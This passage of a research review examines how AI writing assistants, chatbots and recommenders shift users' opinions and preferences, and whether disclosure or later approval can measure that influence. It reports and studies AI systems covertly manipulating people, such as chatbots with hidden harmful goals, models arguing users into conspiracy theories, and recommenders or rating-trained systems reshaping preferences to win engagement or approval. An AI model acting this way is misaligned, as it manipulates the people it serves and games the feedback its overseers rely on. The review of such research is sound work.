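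People may have misremembered their earlier opinions, which would help explain why so few noticed. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view can commit a person to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand. Random assignment should have made the average answer about the same in every group, but the suggestions shifted these answers by 0.14 standard deviations. If current opinions moved about 0.2 toward the assistant's position and remembered opinions moved 0.14 the same way, people would remember a change of only 0.06. Asking them how much they had changed would then miss most of the effect.

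### Warnings before writing and debriefings afterwards

Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether disclosure would help. Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later tested this in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some received suggestions in favor of it from GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favorable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and their attitudes shifted less, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect.

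The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected, so it is not strictly comparable with the control group. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, this group would have started out less favorable to testing, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

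The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so it did not rely on their memory of those opinions. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Again, the attitudes of people who had AI help moved toward the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

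The researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped".

The researchers could still have missed a modest benefit. Suppose they divided the participants evenly among four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with a warning, assistant with a debriefing) and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point. The difference between any two groups would then have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. If a warning removed a third of a half-point shift, that reduction might not have been statistically significant.

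The content of the message also matters, and accounts of it differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. A reader can't tell from a notice about mistakes which way to adjust her opinion.

Suppose a woman writes about the death penalty with an assistant that opposes it, learns of the bias and keeps her new opinion. She could have kept it for any of three reasons, and her survey answer would be the same for each. She may have reconsidered the arguments and found them good, in which case she endorses the result. She may have kept it because nothing in the debriefing made her think about the death penalty again. Or she may accept that the assistant was biased but be sure, as most participants were, that it had no effect on her. She then has no reason to revise her opinion, and keeping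 it is little evidence of whether she would endorse it if she knew how it had formed.

The study doesn't establish why the suggestions worked. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily. If either of the first two explanations is right, a debriefing would be less effective, because the essay still exists and the writer still regards it as her own.

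Warnings do work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had been told about its errors were less likely to repeat them. In the third experiment, however, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them, and helped only when they later made decisions alone. A classification task has right answers, so someone who distrusts the AI can check the item herself, which she cannot do with an opinion on the death penalty.

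Resisting a source that seems biased isn't always an improvement. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought a chatbot was politically biased. The chatbot was arguing against participants' misconceptions and for views that academic economists generally share, so some participants may have rejected a sound argument because of what they had heard about its source.

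### How much people think they were influenced

People can judge an AI's influence better when the influence is open and they can see their earlier opinion. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and rate them again on a scale that marked their first rating. After each item, participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI had influenced their decision. The researchers varied how detailed the responses were and how confident they sounded.

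If x is a person's first rating, y is her second, and a is 1 when the AI supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it, then

belief shift = a × (y − x).

A positive number means that she moved toward the AI's position. The table gives averages.

| Condition | Belief shift | Self-rated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hesitant response | 10.6 | 56.7 |
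| Neutral response | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Confident response | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two columns use different scales, so a rating of 66.6 doesn't mean that people overestimated a shift of 15.4. Their patterns can still be compared, and they agree. People moved further on factual claims than on opinions and also reported more influence on factual claims. Hesitant, confident and neutral responses fall in the same order in both columns.

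Perceived agreement with the AI is an exception to this pattern. People who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points further toward its position than people who thought it agreed. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because someone who already agrees has little room to move. But self-rated influence differed by only about 4 points between the two situations. (It is unclear which was higher, because Wu and colleagues appear to describe this variable's coefficient differently here than for their other outcomes.) People may count it as influence when an AI confirms what they think, even if their stated attitude hardly changes.

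In the factual task, the AI was always right. A participant who moved 40 points because it corrected her about the location of the 2016 Olympics was strongly influenced, but would presumably be glad of it. Knowing the size of an influence, even accurately, doesn't show whether the person approves of it.

### Conspiracy beliefs before and after a correction

In the writing-assistant studies, participants learned about the source during the debriefing but received no new evidence on the issue. In experiments on conspiracy theories, participants received both that information and new evidence.

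*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. Each of them then had a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

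| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (study 1) | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard (study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments (study 3) | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two studies, the chatbot was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at countering them. Participants in the first study rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory higher than the arguments against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and considered the chatbots that made them about equally unbiased.

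After these ratings, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory received a correction. They read that the AI might have given them false information and took a short quiz to check that they had understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had a transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail. Finally, they rated their belief again.

After the correction, belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, ending up 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the experiment. Costello and colleagues conclude that the induced beliefs were correctable. The result is hard to interpret as evidence about reflective endorsement, because the correction both told people that they had acquired the belief from a deceptive source and gave them evidence that the claims were false.

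A person can respond to news of the deception without responding to the rebuttals, or the reverse. Someone who learns that a witness lied has reason to disregard his testimony and return to roughly what she believed before hearing it. Evidence against the claim can take her below that point, even if the witness was sincere. If news of the deception can at most cancel what the first chatbot added, it accounts for no more than about 12 points of the 17.7-point drop in the first study, and the rebuttals account for at least 5.8. That assumption may be wrong, because some people may have become suspicious of a theory that needed a lying chatbot to defend it. Others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want after such a thorough correction.

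Separating the effect of learning about the deception from the effect of the rebuttals would take four groups: one told only about the deception, one given only the rebuttals, one given both and one given neither. These studies had only the group given both, because every participant who had heard arguments for a theory received the full correction. With a group given neither, researchers could also measure how much belief falls simply because people rate it a second time.

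The first conversation may still influence people who end up below their starting point. In the first study, people who heard only arguments against their theory finished 12.1 points below where they began. Those whom the chatbot had first argued into the theory finished 5.8 points below, about 6 points higher than the other group. In the second study, the difference was nearly 10 points. The first conversation may have had a lasting influence, or the correction may have been less persuasive than an ordinary argument against the theory because it was designed to rebut particular claims. To tell which, researchers would need to give the same correction to people who had not heard the case for the theory.

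A chatbot also produced the corrected belief, and in the first study it was the same altered model that had argued for the conspiracy theories. The participants had better evidence for their final belief than for the one they had held minutes before, but the researchers didn't ask whether they approved of how they had reached either belief.

When instructed to be accurate in the third study, the chatbot sometimes declined to argue for the theory, or began arguing for it and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it used true statements that suggested a false conclusion. An automated fact-checker gave its claims an average score of 90 out of 100, almost the same as when it argued against a theory, and belief still rose by 4.8 points. A person misled this way has few false claims to unlearn, so learning about the source might help where rebuttals can't. She needs to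 know that the chatbot chose its facts to support one side, and what it left out.

### Disclosure during the conversation

Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning works only if people see it alongside the biased suggestions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that with a chatbot in their paper *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They asked 488 Americans to choose a topic they wanted advice on, such as managing money, and discuss it with an AI that had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing them toward high-risk financial decisions.

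About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its hidden aim and an explanation of how it might be affecting them.

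Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. After adjusting for differences among topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Participants who saw its disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 against 5.0 on a 7-point scale) and were less inclined to follow its advice.

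The DISARM interface explained the chatbot's tactics and motives and mentioned their possible harms, but it didn't rebut the chatbot's claims one by one. The result suggests that telling people how they are being influenced can reduce the influence, even without much new evidence on the subject. This is compatible with the failure of warnings about writing assistants, because the two disclosures were very different. DISARM appeared during the exchange, pointed to particular phrases and described the chatbot as working against the user. A general notice that a writing tool is biased gives people much less reason to change their minds.

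The experiment can't show whether people reconsidered a belief they had already acquired. Participants rated their beliefs only before and after the whole conversation, and the first notice came after three replies. Some may have moved toward the chatbot's position and then back, while others may never have moved. Some may also have reported less change to avoid looking gullible after seeing the word "manipulative".

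After the final rating, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the hidden goal. They did not ask for another belief rating, which would have shown whether the participants without the interface kept their induced beliefs. Instead, they asked how much the news had changed people's opinion of the chatbot "and/or the information it provided", and the two groups gave similar answers. These answers can't show whether any induced belief remained, because someone could think much worse of the chatbot and still believe what it had told them.

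The disclosures were also more accurate than a real product could currently offer, because they reported the tactic the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply. When the researchers had a separate language model detect the tactics from the text, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. An interface that flagged the wrong replies might mislead people about how they had been influenced.

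### Choice blindness

Disclosure experiments truthfully tell people where an attitude came from, whereas choice blindness experiments mislead them by presenting an answer as theirs when they did not give it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. A researcher showed each of 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The researcher then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On 3 of the 15 rounds, the researcher used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

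Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include participants who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In most cases, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none, so his explanation can't have described what led to his choice.

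The same group extended the method to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). On a clipboard questionnaire, 160 people rated how strongly they agreed with a series of statements. When they turned the page, two of the statements peeled away and exposed versions with the opposite meaning next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden might now appear to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

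*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) reports a similar experiment by the same group, conducted during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. The researchers altered voters' answers to a political survey so that each voter's overall score fell on the other side of the left–right divide. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the resulting score as a description of their views.

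These results show only that people will accept a false record of their attitudes, not that the attitudes change. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues studied whether they do in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In the first of two experiments, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of their answers. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals.

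Everyone rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Attitudes had moved toward the false answers in both groups, and considerably further among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. The researchers call these arguments confabulation, meaning that people sincerely make up reasons without knowing it.

### Inattention, politeness and weak attitudes

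Inattention probably explains part of why participants in these experiments accept a false answer, but not why their opinions are still different a week later. In the 2018 study, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the reversed answers, which suggests that careful checking helps. Participants may have paid less attention when the task was to compare strangers' faces, but those who could look at the photographs for as long as they liked still missed most of the swaps, and it made no detectable difference whether the two faces looked alike.

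Others may have noticed the change but been too polite to point out an apparent mistake, though the interviews after the face experiment count against this. Most of the people who had reported no swap said they would notice such a trick, which someone who had just noticed one and kept quiet would be unlikely to say. Politeness also doesn't easily explain the ratings a week later, when participants no longer had a false answer in front of them. But a wish to appear consistent could have affected those ratings, and it would be stronger in people who had argued for the position.

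The objection about weak attitudes is harder to answer. Someone with no settled opinion on a subject can easily accept a different answer, so the experiment may be creating a view rather than reversing one. Strandberg and colleagues found that people who were more involved in politics did not correct more of the reversals, which is some evidence that the effect extends to people who care about the subject. But someone can care about politics and still have no firm view on a particular tax. Participants corrected half of the reversals, and those may have been the answers they felt most strongly about. That would fit the research that Kanwal and Tran review, in which choosing changes weak preferences most.

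The AI experiments have the same limitation, mostly by design. Jakesch and colleagues picked a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who firmly believed or rejected the conspiracy theory, and Smith and colleagues offered participants the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest. These choices are sensible for detecting an effect, but an attitude created by a short exchange may be just as easy to remove with a correction, and the results may not apply to convictions held for years.

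### When asking for reasons changes the answer

A person who accepts a swapped answer doesn't know that she never gave it, so her acceptance isn't reflective endorsement in the full sense. The experiments are still a serious problem for measuring endorsement. An obvious test of whether someone stands by an attitude is to ask her to explain it, and fluent, sincere reasons would normally count as evidence that she does. In the experiments on moral and political opinions, people gave such reasons for positions they had just rejected.

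The 2018 results also show that explaining an attitude can strengthen it, even when the explanation is meant to test it. If a researcher asks people who have written with a biased assistant why they favor standardized testing, some will find arguments they had not considered before, become surer of their position and then say they endorse it. Part of that endorsement would come from the interview. Researchers can estimate how large that part is by comparing people who explain their attitude with people who only confirm it, as Strandberg and colleagues did.

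The assumptions built into the question also matter. "Why do you favor standardized testing?" presents the attitude as the respondent's own and asks only for reasons to support it. Asking for the best reasons on each side, and telling her what the assistant was set up to promote, would put less pressure on her to defend the position. It would still change what she thinks about, so her answer would be a judgment formed partly during the interview rather than a report of one she already held.

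The judgment can still have some value. A woman who defends government surveillance because a trick questionnaire falsely recorded her as supporting it may come up with a good argument that she had overlooked. If she still finds the argument convincing after learning of the trick, she has a reason for her new opinion that doesn't depend on the false record. An opinion she can defend only by saying she has always thought so rests on the false record alone.

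## Simulated recommender users, scored by their old and new preferences

Researchers can simulate users to find out how much a verdict depends on the choice between old and new preferences, such as the July and September ones in the X experiment. They write the rules by which the simulated users' preferences change, so they know every user's preferences, including those she would have had without the system.

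Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They knew of no earlier framework that accounted for a recommender's influence on its users when choosing which recommender to deploy. They were concerned that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content caters to them. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over a long period can succeed by finding what people like or by shifting their preferences toward ones that produce more engagement.

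### How a simulated user chooses and changes

At each step t, the recommender shows a user some items, she picks one, and her preferences may change before the next step. The model uses these quantities:

- xₜ is the item she picks, described by a list of numbers for its features.
- uₜ is her preferences, a list of the same length that gives the weight she puts on each feature.
- uₜ · xₜ is the item's engagement value to her, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.
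- sₜ is the slate, meaning the items on offer.
- zₜ is her internal state, which includes uₜ and anything else that affects her later behavior, such as what she expects the feed to show next.
- π is the recommender's policy, the rule that turns her past slates and choices into the next slate.

In the experiments, every item and every set of preferences is a point on a circle. The engagement value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the preferences, so it is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

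The user picks item x with a probability proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β × uₜ · x),

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how consistently she follows her preferences. If β is 0, her preferences make no difference. If it is very large, she nearly always takes the item she values most.

The user's preferences then drift toward ones she expects the feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Users start near 130° on the circle. β, which sets how predictably users choose, has a peak of 4 at 270° and a lower peak of 1 at 80°, so a recommender can get the most engagement by moving users to 270°. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built in this incentive and caution that not every real platform will have it.

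### Estimating preferences from slates and choices

A real platform records slates and choices but not preferences, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each without showing it the users' true preferences. The network takes a user's history so far and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might have next. The choice formula converts these probabilities into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices users made.

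The network can then forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a slate, and the simulation samples a choice from the predicted probabilities. It adds the slate and choice to the user's history before the next step. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of the user's preferences.

Earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' preferences, as X's algorithm may have changed people who had used it for years. The researchers therefore trained one network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

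### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues named two paths that they trusted not to go too badly, which they call "safe shifts", and penalized departures from them, without trying to define a bad preference change. On one path, the user keeps her initial preferences, u₀. On the other, which they call her natural preference shift, she develops the preferences she would have had under random recommendations, written here as nₜ. Ideally, they would have used the path of someone able to find and absorb all the available content for herself. Nobody has data on such a person, so they used random recommendations, which at least don't steer the user.

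Let vₜ be the user's preferences on a safe path. The distance between her actual path and the safe one is

D(u, v) = sum over all steps of (uₜ · xₜ − vₜ · xₜ),

averaged over many runs. It measures how much more engaging her chosen items are to her now than they would have been if she had followed the safe path.

The penalized recommender maximizes total engagement minus ν₁ × D(u, u₀) and ν₂ × D(u, n), where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Collecting terms gives, for each step,

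(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(uₜ · xₜ) + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(nₜ · xₜ).

The researchers weighted the three parts equally, which is the same as setting both penalties to 1/3. Their penalized recommender therefore maximizes the average of three engagement scores, each computed from a different set of preferences for the same items.

### One set of recommendations, three scores

The table gives total scores when the researchers trained and evaluated the recommenders with the users' true preferences and the rules by which those preferences changed. The long-term recommenders learned by trial and error to maximize their total score over many steps, while the myopic ones considered only the current step.

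| Evaluating preferences | Long-term, unpenalized | Long-term, penalized | Myopic, unpenalized | Myopic, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at each step (uₜ) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 6.20 |
| Her initial preferences (u₀) | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 | 3.61 |
| Those she would have had under random recommendations (nₜ) | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 | 3.10 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 9.69 | 12.90 |

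The unpenalized long-term recommender scores best of the four, and the penalized one worst, when each is judged by the preferences it produced. The penalized one scores higher than the unpenalized one when both are judged by either of the other two sets of preferences. A platform that measured only engagement would deploy the recommender that had moved its users' preferences furthest from where they began.

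Some scores are negative because preferences and items are positions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preference. Suppose a recommender has moved a user from 130° to 270° and now shows her an item at 270°. The item is worth 1, the maximum, by her current preferences, but −0.77, the cosine of 140°, by her initial ones. If random recommendations would have moved her to 80° instead, the item is worth −0.98 by the preferences she would have had then.

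Carroll and colleagues treat the sum as a better measure of what is good for the user than any single score. The penalized recommender leads on the sum, 16.05 to 6.33, but it was trained to maximize that sum, so the lead mainly shows that the training worked and is weak evidence that users were treated better. Whether users are better off depends on how well the two safe paths are justified, and on whether a point of engagement means the same under old and new preferences.

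The distance penalty discourages moving users toward what the recommender shows them, but it allows some other changes in their preferences. For the penalized long-term recommender, D(u, u₀) is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. The two scores would be equal if users had kept their initial preferences, so their preferences must have changed, yet the penalty became a small bonus. Similarly, a user who moves from 180° to 80° while choosing items at 130° has a distance of zero, since both positions are 50° from the items.

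When the researchers used the network's estimates to score the unpenalized long-term recommender, its score rose from −0.08 to 1.28 by initial preferences and from −1.09 to 2.05 by the random-recommendation path. The penalized recommender still had the higher sum, 14.87 to 8.91. A platform relying on the estimates would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how badly the unpenalized one served users' earlier preferences.

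### How the faults of clicks carry over

The network can infer preferences from choices only because the choice formula assumes that people are more likely to pick what they value more. If someone clicks out of habit, or because an item is moreish in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, the network will attribute the click to their preferences.

Estimates of initial preferences have the same fault. Suppose a woman joins a platform with a habit of reading gossip that she would like to lose. Her estimated u₀ includes the habit, so the penalty counts against showing her what she would rather read. None of the three scores in the table measures endorsement either. The score of −0.08, for example, means that the items would not have engaged users as they were at the start, not that those users would have objected to them on reflection.

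Better prediction of choices won't necessarily solve this, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. In the formula, only the product of β and uₜ matters, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly may produce the same clicks as someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Carroll and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by assuming they knew β. In their tests, a moderately wrong β did little damage. Larger errors made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform would notice, but it can't detect an error this way when two explanations predict the same clicks.

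The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, so the model has no equivalent of closing the app.

### How the assumed psychology changes the estimate

Any forecast of preference change depends on how preferences respond to content. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that models of this response should start from effects that psychologists have observed, and they formalize three:

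- Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often. In one experiment, each additional exposure to a product shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale.
- Operant conditioning: people move toward content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse.
- Hedonic adaptation: people's enjoyment returns to a baseline. In another experiment, listeners' rating of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

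For mere exposure, the rule is

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ(xₜ − uₜ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to the item that the user's preferences move each time.

Suppose a woman dislikes sports, and her preferences are simplified to a single number between −1 and 1 that starts at −0.5. With γ = 0.1, her preference after ten sports items, each with a value of 1, is 1 − 1.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.48. After ten random items averaging 0, it would be −0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = −0.17. The estimated effect of the sports feed is the difference, 0.65.

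Under hedonic adaptation, with −0.5 as her baseline, she eventually returns to −0.5 after either feed, so there is no lasting effect. Under operant conditioning, even the direction of the effect depends on the quality of the items, since disappointing matches would make her like sports less. Three researchers using different models could therefore see the same ten recommendations and forecast a large lasting change, no lasting change, or a change in the opposite direction.

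The assumed psychology also changes the natural preference shift that a recommender is compared against. Under mere exposure, random recommendations pull everyone's preferences toward the average of the catalog, so over a long enough period every user would end up with the same bland tastes. Few people would call that their natural development, and penalizing departures from it would discourage a recommender from supporting a distinctive interest. Under hedonic adaptation, users instead return to their own baselines.

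Learning the rule from data, as the simulation study did, is better than guessing it. But the network learned from ten-step histories of users who all followed the same rule. If people's tastes take months to return to normal, a few weeks of records will make a temporary change look permanent.

Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their models fit real platforms. They note that the models treat seeing an item and choosing it as the same thing. They also note that behaviorists developed operant conditioning to explain behavior, so using it to describe changes in preferences requires an additional assumption.

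### A formal model of changing preferences

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences and how they change would not determine which preferences to use in judging a system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, isolate this problem by assuming such knowledge. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions step by step, each action may change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the person's scoring can change too. It has these parts:

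- s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action.
- θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that someone in state θ gives to action a when it changes the world from s to s′.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.

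A person in one cognitive state can evaluate what happens to them in another. Bob, the main example, dislikes conspiracy theories and would not want an AI to show them to him even if he came to believe them. At every step, the AI either leaves him alone or shows him conspiracy theories, and seeing them turns him into a believer. As a believer, he wants the AI to show them to him at every step, even when he doesn't believe them and would rather not see them.

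In his original state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives them −100 and 100, respectively. The table shows the totals over five steps.

| Evaluating preferences | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Those he ends up with | 50 | 500 |
| Those he starts with | 50 | −500 |
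| Those he would have had without the AI | 50 | −500 |

Converting Bob loses the AI 100 at the first step and gains it 100 at each later one. By the preferences Bob has at each step, converting him gives a total score of 100(H − 1) − 100 over H steps, compared with 10H for leaving him alone, so converting him scores higher when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two possible cognitive states and a permanent switch between them. An AI that maximizes the scores a person gives at each step will influence her if it plans far enough ahead and her long-run average score after the influence is higher than any she could get without it.

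One reply is that Bob is better off because he is enjoying himself, but this assumes that his scores before and after the change are on a common scale. In another of the paper's examples, the person would rather be left alone both before and after the AI influences him. After the influence, he gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced, while his earlier scores are lower. An AI that adds up the scores as he gives them will keep influencing him because his scores are higher in that state, even though he objects in both.

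### When a system shapes the approval it is judged by

Bob approves of what the AI did to him, but the AI produced that approval, so counting it in the AI's favor would be circular. A system trained to win approval can succeed by doing what people would have wanted anyway, or by changing them until they are satisfied with what it does.

Suppose that half of the shifts a recommender might cause are ones people would want if they were fully informed, and that people later approve of 95% of those shifts and 30% of the others. A person's approval then raises the probability that her shift was a wanted one from 50% to 76%. But if training on approval has taught the recommender to make people approve of 95% of the unwanted shifts too, the probability stays at 50% and her approval is no evidence. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of later approval as evidence depends on how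 often the system could have obtained it for a change the person had reason to reject.

Approval after influence may still be worth something in some cases. In a companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energized, is glad of the nudge, and then wants to be nudged even when she is tired. The researchers gave this case exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would accept the nudge and reject the conspiracy theories, but no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Any difference between them must come from facts the model leaves out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are false or, as some philosophers hold, how the preference came about.

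### Why initial preferences are not a neutral standard

Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people want, because he started out skeptical. If he had been a believer at the start, the same standard would require the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to win him back if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorses when he first arrives. If he endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it. Asking him again later may not help, since a client kept in the same state will give the same answers.

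People also change their minds for good reasons. In another example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. By her initial preferences, the assistant should refuse. But if she was worried about an illness and has since recovered, refusing would hold her to a decision that no longer makes sense.

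Using a person's initial preferences as the standard also doesn't guarantee that an AI will leave those preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life −10 at each step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still judges by his original ambition.

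### Eight objectives and the data they need

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might maximize. The objectives differ in which preferences they use for evaluation or in how they limit what the AI may do. The data requirements in the table follow from the objectives' definitions.

| Objective | Evaluating preferences | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Ratings or clicks throughout use | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
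| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ratings of the whole experience afterward | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Ratings, before use, of anything the AI might do | Locks people in, or pushes them as it does Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Evidence on how unexposed people change, and their ratings of the AI's actions | Rules out help that goes beyond this path, and still pushes Derek |
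| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, if they follow the same path as without the AI | Ratings throughout use, and evidence that the AI leaves the path unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the current step only | Immediate ratings or clicks | Permits influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Ratings by people who have those preferences, or a model of them | Someone must choose the set, which may be unattainable |
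| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Ratings under each set, both with and without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

The researchers see recommenders trained to maximize long-run engagement as close to the real-time objective. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the final-reward objective, because people compare answers after reading them. A flattering answer can then get a higher rating by changing how the reader judges it. The researchers note that both comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions.

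A short planning horizon does not reliably prevent manipulation, for two reasons. First, clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a myopic recommender will choose it where one that plans ahead would not. Second, a recommender may be less myopic than it seems. If it picks each video by predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as one trained to plan ahead.

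ParetoUD, which the researchers propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. It requires that, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

(expected total value of the AI's policy under θ) ≥ (expected total value of inaction under θ).

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever he became, he would think either career better than staying stuck. The AI may therefore encourage him to choose. But it may also push him toward either career, and the rule doesn't specify which, even though the choice will determine much of his life.

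In Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing passes the test. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. A cognitive state can block an action even if the person would enter that state only because of the AI, so a system that can change people in more ways may face more objections to anything it does.

Collecting the data would be harder than stating the rules. The researchers suggest surveying many different people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state evaluate events alike and change in the same way. To learn how Bob would feel as a conspiracy theorist, one would ask existing conspiracy theorists, though they may differ from someone an algorithm recently converted. Clicks can easily provide data for the real-time and myopic objectives, but with the faults already described. For the other objectives, researchers would need people's judgments of experiences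 they haven't had, or judgments from people who never used the system.

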